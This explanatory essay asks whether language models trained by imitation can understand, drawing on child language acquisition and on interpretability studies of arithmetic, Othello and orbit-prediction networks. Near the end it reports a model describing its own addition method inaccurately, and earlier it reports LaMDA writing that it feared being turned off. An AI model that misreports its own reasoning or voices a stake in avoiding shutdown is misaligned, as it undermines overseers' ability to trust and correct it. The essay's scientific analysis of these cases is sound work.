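# Does learning by imitation rule out understanding in language models?

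## How language models and children learn from other people's words

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and it is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Because the training consists of guessing what somebody wrote next, many people conclude that a language model can only mimic, not understand. Children also learn language from other people's words, partly by repeating them, and they do come to understand. Psychologists' knowledge of children therefore provides a way to check that conclusion.

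### Predicting the next token

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights to improve the network's output.

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. At each position in the text, the model receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then compares this output with the token that comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call the method self-supervised for this reason in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*.

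The comparison yields a number, the loss, and training tries to make it small:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the actual next token)

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) introduces prediction with the opening "I want a scoop of". Most people would continue with "ice cream", though Kennington was thinking of guacamole. Suppose a model treats "ice" and "guacamole" as single tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. Using the natural logarithm, the loss is about 0.69 if the text continues with "ice" and about 4.6 if it continues with "guacamole". The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

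The loss uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply. Two tokens in a row with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.005, and minus the logarithm of 0.005 is about 5.3, which is the sum of the two tokens' losses. So a low average loss over a document means that the model assigns a high probability to the whole document exactly as its author wrote it. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

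This loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word the author wrote. If that word was "sorbet", the model gets no credit for predicting "gelato", even if "gelato" would have been reasonable. The target is what a particular person wrote, whether or not it was true or fair. Jurafsky and Martin list some things a model might learn from such targets. "The square root of 4 is 2" could teach it a little arithmetic, or just one memorised fact. A sentence that describes roses, dahlias and peonies as flowers could teach it how kinds of things relate. Many sentences that begin "The professor said that he" could teach it to associate professors with men.

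When a trained model generates text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and picks again. In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each token from the author's actual preceding words, even if its earlier guesses were poor, so it never has to continue text it generated itself.

### What happens after pretraining

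Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a phase called pretraining. For many current models, the pretraining data includes more than text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video alongside web documents and code. Such models may still start with text alone. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models that handle text, pictures and sound, describes a text-only stage followed by a stage on mixed material. The Pro model was trained on 27 trillion tokens in the text stage and 3 trillion in the mixed stage, and the Flash model on 26 trillion and 22 trillion.

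Post-training is the later phase, which shapes the model with examples, human ratings or checked answers. It commonly starts with instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before and only the texts differ, so the model is still learning from what others produced. Human ratings add a different signal. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pays workers through outside platforms to make such choices, among other tasks.

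Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the check can replace the human rater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

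"Trained only to predict text" therefore describes just one phase of training, and for many models it doesn't fully describe even that phase. Pretraining is still important. Jurafsky and Martin credit it with the knowledge behind the models' performance on language tasks, and the later steps start with a network that can already write fluent prose.

### From babbling to sentences

Children start with sounds. By six months, most babies recognise the basic sounds of their native language, according to *Speech and Language Developmental Milestones*, a checklist from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD). At about seven months they begin to babble syllables that combine a consonant and a vowel, and at about ten months these syllables begin to sound more like the language around them. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, the cognitive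 scientist Michael Frank compares babbling to a beginner strumming the open strings of a guitar, a comparison he got from his father-in-law, a speech pathologist. Babies learning a sign language babble with their hands.

Children say their first words at about twelve months, and by then they usually understand more than they can say. On the NIDCD checklist, babies respond to words such as "cup" and "juice" in the months when they can say one or two words. *On the Emergence of Phonological Knowledge and on Motor Planning*, a study that models how speech develops, cites figures for American English showing that at 18 months, three quarters of typically developing children understand about 150 words and can say about 50.

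Children usually start combining two words ("More cookie") in the second half of their second year, and most do so by about age two. *Spoken language delay in toddlerhood predicts late childhood language outcomes in dyslexia* classed a child as delayed if such phrases arrived after 24 months. Children begin using sentences of four or more words between three and four, and something close to adult grammar between four and five. These ages are approximate. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Hearing, Speech, and Language Milestones for Children Birth to 5 Years* gives age ranges within which 75% of children show a skill, and warns that children differ even within one family.

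Children keep learning words as they grow up, and later much of this learning comes from print. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that young people must learn about seven to ten words a day to reach the vocabulary of a typical 20-year-old, and they cite research suggesting that most of this happens as a by-product of reading. So educated adults, like language models, learned a good part of their vocabulary from text, although they could already talk when they did.

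### Terms for comparing the two

"Imitation" has two senses that are easy to confuse in arguments about language models. In psychology, to imitate is to reproduce what another person did because they did it. A toddler who sees her father hold a phone to his ear, and then holds a banana to her own, is imitating him. In machine learning, imitation means training on examples of what others produced. A program that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers learns by imitation in this sense, and so does a language model in pretraining. This kind of learning doesn't require the learner to notice that another person was involved. The term also specifies only where the examples came from, not what the learner has to work out to match them.

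Statistical learning means picking up regularities in what occurs together or in sequence, without instruction. For example, someone who has played an album many times will think of the opening of the next song as one ends, without having tried to memorise the order. Words have such regularities too. In a small example from Kennington, "apricot" and "pineapple" both appear near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" appear near "data" and "function". A program that only counts neighbouring words can separate the fruits from the other two.

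Psychologists use the term joint attention for two people attending to the same thing, each aware that the other is doing so. For example, a boy in a pushchair points at a dog and looks round to see whether his mother is looking too, and she says "dog". Because he hears the word while they are both looking at the dog and know it, he can much more easily tell what it means. Researchers disagree about how much children depend on such moments. Kennington holds that joint attention is necessary for the first words that children learn, while *On the Emergence of Phonological Knowledge and on Motor Planning* makes the weaker claim that it is an important vehicle for learning them.

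Intention-reading is working out what someone means or is trying to do. If you find someone hammering nails into an expensive coffee table and shout "What are you doing?", the answer "hammering nails" would be correct but wouldn't tell you what you wanted to know. Kennington uses this example to show that the meaning of an utterance can go beyond its words, since you are really asking why, and complaining. Young children face simpler versions of the problem. Frank describes a study in which an adult set out a ball and another toy, asked the child to look at the ball, and then used a made-up word to ask where "the blicket" was. Children often looked at the adult as if to ask which toy that was. Older ones might ask aloud, or point at a toy and wait to see if they had guessed right. Frank was interested in whether children keep track of their own uncertainty, but the look also suggests that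 they take the adult to have something in mind.

Grounding is a connection between words and the things they are about. Perception, action or some other causal link can supply it. Most people know what a chair is from having seen chairs and sat in them. Kennington likes to ask students what "red" means. They can say that it is a color or mention wavelengths of light, but they didn't learn the word that way, and small children pick out red things without any of that knowledge. Grounding can also be a matter of degree. A person who has only heard that a zebra looks like a striped horse knows something about zebras, though less than a person who has seen one.

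Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. It differs from what the word conveys. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus, but they describe it in different ways. The form of language is its observable side, the marks or sounds, and the meaning is what they convey. A traveller looking at a street sign in a script she can't read can see the form, and could even copy it, without knowing whether the sign means "hospital" or "no parking".

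### Why children are a fair test

According to the popular argument, language models are more or less like that traveller. The argument is that they learn by imitating what people wrote, and imitation can reproduce the form of language without its meaning, so a model only mimics and never understands, however fluent it becomes.

Children are a fair test of this argument because they also learn language from other people. If learning from other people's words were enough to rule out understanding, in whatever sense the argument intends, children would not understand either, and they plainly do. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to point to another difference between children and models, and there are many candidates. Children see and touch what people talk about, take part in conversations, work out what others intend, and act on the world and find out what happens. They also need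 far fewer words than a model does, though that difference might concern only how fast they learn.

Researchers can test these candidate ingredients in two ways. The first is to study removal cases, people who lacked one of the ingredients. Some of them still learned language, as blind children do without sight, and others failed to. If people who lack an ingredient still come to understand language, that ingredient isn't required, at least for people, who may have made up for it in some other way. The second is the addition experiment, in which researchers train a model with an ingredient that text lacks, such as images, and compare it with the same model trained without it.

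## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

Written out in steps, the argument that language models only mimic goes like this:

1. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote.
2. A learner that learns by imitation acquires only the surface of what it imitates.
3. Understanding is more than surface.
4. So language models do not understand.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, as long as the words keep the same meaning throughout. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since a tourist can read a sentence from a phrasebook in a good accent without knowing what it means. Premise 1 is true of pretraining, though only in the machine-learning sense of "imitation", and it fits later stages of training less well.

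The remaining premise, premise 2, sounds right partly because it brings to mind a parrot, which repeats sounds it has heard. A language model has a harder task, since it has to give high probabilities to the words of texts it hasn't met before. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe sceptics as thinking that the model tallies how often "dog" follows "The best pet is a", how often "cat" does, and so on at an enormous scale. They object that the training objective reveals little about how a network meets it, and they cite research that looked inside models and found more than tallies. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar objection with an analogy. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproducing. The analogy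 shows only that the training method doesn't settle whether a model gets beyond the surface, so premise 2 needs evidence of its own.

### Impossible, unlikely, inefficient or unknowable

People who say that models don't understand can mean different things. Some mean that understanding is impossible in principle for a system that learns only from text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, quote the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote that such a system would not come close to human intelligence even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also make an in-principle claim, using a story about an eavesdropping octopus, similar to John Searle's older Chinese room story. In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, 51%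 agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Others claim only that current models probably don't understand. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) contrasts Bender and Koller's outright dismissal with the approach of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who collect mistakes that they think reveal a lack of understanding. Such a list is relevant evidence, but it goes out of date as models improve, and it can't show that the mistakes are permanent.

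Someone could also think that text can produce understanding, but only very inefficiently. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) estimate that a ten-year-old has experienced about 100 million words of language, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on about 200 billion. The text stage for MiMo-V2.6's Pro model used 27 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the child's total. But anyone who bases their objection on this difference has conceded that text can produce understanding.

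Finally, some people doubt that anyone could tell whether a language model understands. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, an early language model, read a short argument and chose which of two statements was consistent with it. One argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it isn't. BERT did nearly as well as people. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the group removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that much larger models could pass any test by using clues that nobody has spotted. If they are right, it is as hard to justify confidently denying that a model understands as it is to justify confidently claiming that it does.

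Evidence about children bears mainly on the in-principle claim. If even one person came to understand language without some ingredient, that would refute the claim that every learner needs it, but it would be little evidence about whether a particular model understands.

### Five senses of "understanding"

Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding, but they suggest there may be several kinds. At least five matter here. The word "hot" can illustrate them all if we compare a two-year-old whose father has warned her about the stove, a man in Norway who has read many books about Death Valley but has never been there, and a model trained on text alone.

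One way to understand a word is to draw correct inferences from it. The two-year-old hears that her soup is hot and waits, but can't work out much more. The man can work out that a hiker in Death Valley should carry a lot of water and start before dawn. A current model can give the same advice and explain why a metal slide burns more than a wooden one in the same sun, so in this sense it understands the word far better than the child does. Philosophers who hold a conceptual role view think connections like these make up most of a word's meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises replies to the sceptics, points out that many human concepts, such as "quark" and "prime number", don't come directly from perception either.

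Another way to understand a subject is to have a mental model of it that can be applied to new questions. In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader might picture him scraping it off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together. Casto and colleagues argue that the brain's language system can't form this picture by itself. It provides only a shallow understanding, knowing how people talk about things, and other parts of the brain have to build the mental model. They consider early language models such as GPT-2 the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding.

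Beckmann and Queloz divide this kind of understanding into levels, each of which involves grasping connections. For "hot", the lowest level would be recognising that "scalding" and "40 degrees in the shade" both describe heat. The next would be keeping track of the current facts, such as that coffee poured an hour ago is no longer hot. The highest would be grasping a principle that connects such facts, such as that heat flows from warmer things to cooler ones. The two-year-old has a small working model, since she keeps away from the stove while dinner is cooking. The man has built a larger one from his books and can use it to guess where in the valley he might find shade. The language model could have something similar, or it could be combining many separate associations. We can't tell which from good answers alone because, as Beckmann and Queloz emphasise, a single model can use both sound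 methods and crude shortcuts.

Understanding can also mean that one's words refer to things. When the two-year-old says "hot", she is talking about something she has felt. The man has felt heat too, but when he says "Death Valley", he is talking about a place he knows only through other people's words. The language model has learned all its words from other people's words, without sensing anything they refer to. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, thinks that a community of speakers can connect words to things their user has never sensed. On this view, someone who has only read about Barack Obama can still talk about him, because the chain of people who used the name leads back to Obama. Whether the chain extends to language models is disputed.

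Grasping what a speaker means is another sense of understanding. When the father shouts "Hot!" as his daughter reaches for a pan, he is telling her to stop more than describing the pan, and she stops. If the man in Norway suggests a trip in July and his friend says "Isn't it hot there?", he should gather that she would rather not go. A text-trained model has to work out what people want from written words, with no face, tone of voice or hand near a pan to go on. Bender and Koller were concerned with this sense, since they define meaning as a relation between the form of language and what a speaker intends to communicate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that training on form alone doesn't give a system a speaker's intentions, but argues that this leaves the question of reference open.

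The last sense is conscious or felt understanding. The two-year-old knows what heat feels like, and so does the man, though he has never felt heat like Death Valley's. Mitchell and Krakauer report the sceptics' example of a tickle, a word that a model can use without ever having had the sensation. Chalmers compares a being that has language but no other senses to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can talk knowledgeably about red, but her grasp of it is incomplete. Felt understanding also includes the feeling of having understood, which can be mistaken. "More people have been to Russia than I have" seems fine to many readers until they try to say what it means, and Casto and colleagues use it as an example of a sentence that makes no sense.

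These abilities tend to go together in people. A teacher who hears a pupil explain why a metal spoon gets hot in tea will expect him to predict what a wooden one would do. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that such inferences are largely reliable for people but risky for language models, in which several mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. It is also risky to infer understanding in one of the five senses of the word from understanding in another. The two-year-old has felt heat and grasps her father's warning but can infer very little, while the model infers a great deal and may never have felt anything. Which of them understands "hot" better depends on which sense of "understand" is meant.

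### Why imitation can't be the whole obstacle

The two-year-old learned to say "hot" by repeating her father, and she came to understand the word. Premise 2 covers everything that learns by imitation, so it is false as stated.

A defender of the argument could reply that the child copied a person who was trying to tell her something, whereas the model adjusts its probabilities to match a file. Or the defender could say that the child doesn't learn by imitation alone, since she has also felt the warmth of the stove. Either reply might be right, but the objection is now that the model lacks something the child has, not that it learns by imitation. The defender therefore has to change premise 2 to "A learner that learns by imitation and lacks X acquires only the surface", and add the premise that language models lack X.

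Chalmers examines the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He imagines a being that has never sensed anything but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes, and he finds no good reason to think such a being impossible. It also isn't obvious that models lack senses. If a sense is just a way of taking in information from outside, text input might count as one, but if sensing requires rich experience, even a model that processes video might not have any senses.

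Chalmers's conclusion is limited, since he doesn't argue that language models think. The comparison with children is limited too. It removes one reason to believe that models can't understand, but gives no reason to believe that they do.

### How to test what is missing

The main candidates for X are perception, conversation, intention-reading and action. The table gives a removal case and an addition experiment for each.

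| Ingredient | Removal case | Addition experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People born blind or deaf | Train a model on pictures or sound as well as text |
| Conversation | People who met language but had nobody to talk with | Let a model learn from exchanges with a partner |
| Intention-reading | People who find it hard to tell what others mean | Train a model to work out a speaker's goal |
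| Action | People who could hardly move from early in life | Let a model act in a real or simulated setting and observe the results |

Warstadt and Bowman explain how to interpret experiments that withhold an advantage from a model, and their reasoning also applies to people. A learner that succeeds without the advantage didn't need it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the advantage may have been necessary or the learner may have lacked something else. Warstadt and Bowman want to learn about human children, so they discount a model that succeeds only because it reads far more than a child hears. That objection doesn't apply here, because a model's coming to understand from trillions of words would still refute the claim that text can't produce understanding.

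It also matters when people succeed, because if those who lack an ingredient catch up with everyone else, the ingredient affected only how fast they learned. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used parents' reports to study which words blind and deaf toddlers say. Before age two, these children said some words for things they couldn't perceive, but they were less likely to say them than words for things they could. Perception seems to help children say such words but not to be necessary, although saying a word isn't the same as understanding it.

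Removal cases rarely isolate the effect of a single loss. Warstadt and Bowman recall that in the thirteenth century the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II had children brought up without any language, to find out which one they knew from birth. Nobody could ethically repeat this, so researchers depend on circumstances they didn't choose, in which one loss often brings another. According to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, only about 5% of deaf children are born into deaf families that sign. Many of the others get their first full access to a language late, so if a deaf child has trouble with language, the cause may be that she lacked a language she could perceive, rather than deafness itself.

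Cases where a person succeeds without one ingredient can mislead too, because the person still has the others. Chalmers points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and is a common example of learning without the senses, had touch, taste, smell and the sense of her own body, and wasn't born deaf or blind. He knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth, and thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes research on children with hearing loss as a way to uncover the strategies they use in place of the usual cues. Even if people can succeed without any one ingredient, they might still fail without all of them, and a text-only model lacks perception, live conversation and bodily action all at once.

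Addition experiments are easier to control, but they can miss an effect if their tests are too narrow. In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) trained small models on about 10 million words, roughly the amount of language a child hears. Each word or part of a word normally starts training as a list of random numbers. If people had used it to label parts of pictures, Bylinina replaced the random numbers with ones computed from those pictures. The models were then trained on text as usual and compared with otherwise identical models that had random starts. On most of the standard tests, which are largely about grammar, the pictures made no consistent difference. On a test of what objects are like, such as whether a banana is yellow, all nine models with visual starts did better than their counterparts, by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

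Bylinina then built a test of visual properties from pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", and the visual start gave an advantage of two to three points. Accuracy rose by about three points when both nouns in a pair had pictures and by about one point for the other pairs. But the nouns that people label in pictures also tend to be common, and once Bylinina adjusted for how often the words appeared in the training text, both groups gained about one point. So the pictures helped, but the test couldn't show that they helped by connecting particular words to the things they name.

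The result can also depend on the model. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) reports that training with images made speech-based models worse at grouping words by meaning, although earlier studies had found that it made text-based models better. Even when training with images helps, it may not have given the model a new kind of connection between words and things. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with and without image training got similar scores on standardised tests such as law exams. He suggests that where the version with image training did slightly better, the images may have contained facts that the text didn't.

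### Conscious understanding

These methods can provide evidence about inference, usable models, reference and grasping what speakers mean, but they can't settle whether a language model has conscious understanding. Removal cases can take away one kind of experience without taking away consciousness. A girl born blind is conscious whether or not she learns the word "red", and learning to use it well doesn't give her the experience of seeing red. If a language model answers questions about colour better after training on pictures, the extra information would explain the improvement whether or not the model feels anything.

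Philosophers call an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences a "zombie". Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, point out that such a being is possible only if experience has no irreplaceable role in producing behaviour. They contrast it with a "semantic zombie", which would talk just like a person although its words referred to nothing. They think the possibility of a semantic zombie needs more defence than it usually gets, because the reason to believe in mental representations is that they explain behaviour. Behaviour is therefore better evidence about whether a speaker's words refer to anything than about whether the speaker has experiences.

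We infer that a toddler feels heat from her behavior and her body, not from her having learned the word. She pulled her hand away and cried before she could talk, and she has the same kind of skin and nerves as adults who say that burns hurt. A text-trained model has no skin or nerves to support its description of a burn, and it learned the words from people who have both.

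## Checking whether a text predictor learns more than surface patterns

The child who learned "hot" from her father also had a stove to learn from, so imitation might still teach only surface patterns to a model that has nothing but text. Asking the model questions and judging its answers wouldn't settle this, because the people who wrote its training text mostly understood what they were writing about. The text is therefore full of signs of understanding, which a model could reproduce without understanding anything.

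### Why good answers are weak evidence

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a language model, wrote that it had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine believed that LaMDA could feel. Google fired him for breaking its data security rules and called his claims "wholly unfounded". In an essay on the website YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch use the case to explain what they call the gaming problem. When a person says she is frightened, that is evidence that she is, because people mostly say so when it's true. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of fear that people found believable, and a system built to continue such text would produce similar words whether or not it felt anything.

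Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces under pressure, so trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. The grimace would be good evidence of pain in a person, but the robot only converts a pressure reading into a facial expression.

Birch (2024) explains in *Testing for Sentience in AI* that collecting more signs doesn't help much either. To find out whether octopuses feel pain, scientists look for many different signs, such as tending a wound, because an animal that felt nothing would be unlikely to show them all. Unlike an octopus, a language model has read about how animals in pain behave, so it could imitate such signs without feeling anything.

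The problem Andrews and Birch raise about evidence of feeling also affects evidence of understanding. A model can write "I see, so the heat moves from the tea into the spoon" because people write such things. A correct answer to a new question is better evidence, since the model has no text to copy it from. But with trillions of tokens of training text, it's hard to be sure that a question is new, and a model can also answer correctly by using clues in the wording, as BERT did on the argument test. Researchers can't simply withhold the relevant text. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) discusses a proposal to test for consciousness only in systems that have had no access to writing about it, and objects that a language model trained without such writing presumably couldn't understand the test.

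None of this shows that understanding is absent. A pupil who saw the exam answers in advance may still know the subject, but her mark is no longer evidence that she does. Her teacher could look at her working instead. Andrews and Birch similarly recommend examining an AI's computations rather than its behaviour. Birch wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet do this reliably for large language models. Researchers have made much more progress with small networks.

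### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 51 comes after 50.

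For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training sums), the network memorised answers, so it soon got the training sums right but did badly on sums it had never seen. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It puts each number on a circle, as an angle. On the simplest such circle, every step is 1/113 of a full turn, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. Together they make 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, and 117.9 degrees is where 37 is. Going round the circle takes care of the subtraction. The network represents the angles by their sines and cosines and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

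cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The sine has a matching formula. For each possible answer, the network then computes the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the gap is zero, so the right answer scores highest. On the simplest circle, the right answer, 37, would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large as on the simplest circle. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

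To check this account, the researchers removed the five circles' contribution from the network's output, and performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything except that contribution, performance improved slightly.

So a network can meet its training objective in very different ways. The network got the training sums right both when it had memorised them and when it was adding by rotation, and its loss on them stayed flat while the second method replaced the first. The change depended on weight decay, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours a compact procedure over thousands of stored answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks only memorised the sums. The procedure can also vary. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research in which some transformers learned this kind of addition with a "Clock" algorithm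 and others with a less familiar one called "Pizza".

### Reading and editing an Othello board

Addition follows one exact rule, whereas ordinary text only partly describes the situations it is about. Transcripts of the board game Othello are a little closer to ordinary text. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, such as F4, and doesn't record which colour is on each square.

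Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of 20 million random legal games of Othello, without any information about the rules or the board. In games that were not in its training data, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a model on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been relying on memorised transcripts.

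Li and colleagues then used a probe to look for the board inside the network. As a network processes a transcript, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict something from those numbers, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. At its best, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe trained on activations from an untrained network. This comparison was necessary because a probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves.

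A probe can also fail because it is trained to detect the wrong thing. Li and colleagues had poor results with linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

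Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses the information it contains. To test this, both groups changed the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe would report a different board, for example with one white disc turned black. They left the transcript unchanged and checked whether the network now predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg counted an average of 2.7 errors per position, judged against the altered board, without the change to the activations and 0.10 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. A look-up table of past games would have no entry for such a board, so *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the network is unlikely to be using a table like this.

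*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the premise that a text predictor learns only surface patterns. The researchers trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. Compared directly, the network's internal representations of the board in the two games had a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. Rotating one set of representations to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure on shuffled representations reached only 0.68. The researchers then gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through, and it predicted the right moves in the scrambled names. This suggests that the network had learned something that stayed the same when the names, which are the surface of a transcript, changed.

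So a system that learns only by predicting the next token can learn more than surface patterns. But even this network doesn't seem to use a single method. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that in the second half of a game, it often arrived at the legal moves before it had completed its internal board. Simpler rules may work when few squares are empty. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar internal models in networks trained on chess and in large language models, which represent places and dates. But it adds that these tasks are too complex to show which of their regularities produce the internal structure.

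### Programs, bridges and rhymes

Computer programs are a step closer to ordinary language, and their meaning can be defined exactly. If a program sets x to 3 and then adds 2, x is now 5, although "5" appears nowhere in the text. Jin and Rinard, in *Can Chatbots “Understand”?*, trained a transformer to predict the next token in a collection of programs, each preceded by examples of what it should do. As the model wrote new programs, a linear probe could read from its activations both the state the program had reached and states it would reach later. The correct programs it wrote were also shorter on average than those in the training data. Jin and Rinard take this as evidence that the model wasn't just reproducing its training data. But a short program has fewer places for errors, so one would expect the correct programs to be shorter anyway.

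Researchers look inside large language models for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable. Beckmann and Queloz describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name or calls it "the colored bridge in SF". It responds in many languages, and also to a picture of the bridge. When researchers at Anthropic held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. A tally of which words follow which wouldn't produce a single feature that responds across languages and pictures and changes the model's answers when adjusted, though whether the feature refers to the bridge is a separate question.

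Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing to follow how features affected one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, worked on particular prompts. In one case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. So a model that outputs one token at a time can prepare for a word several tokens ahead. The model had also been through post-training, so next-token prediction may not fully explain this ability.

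The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the total while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This is a small example of the gaming problem, because the explanation matched what people write about addition and not what the network had done. The model did have a method, but its explanation would have misled anyone trying to learn what that method was. The researchers got a satisfying account from tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

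### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its outputs. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems,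 none of them Newton's. One, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), didn't include distance. When the researchers gave another model the masses, relative positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law from every sample.

The researchers tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small number of labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 out of 1, no better than the 0.708 scored by a transformer without that earlier training, though the earlier training did help some other types of network. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some squares wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

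The editing experiments can also be right, since they show that a network uses an internal board to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues show that it may not use that board for anything else. A person who had followed a game could easily say which player had more discs. If understanding means having a mental model that can be applied to new questions, the transformer did poorly. Its training did little to improve this, because the best prediction is the same for any two boards that allow the same moves.

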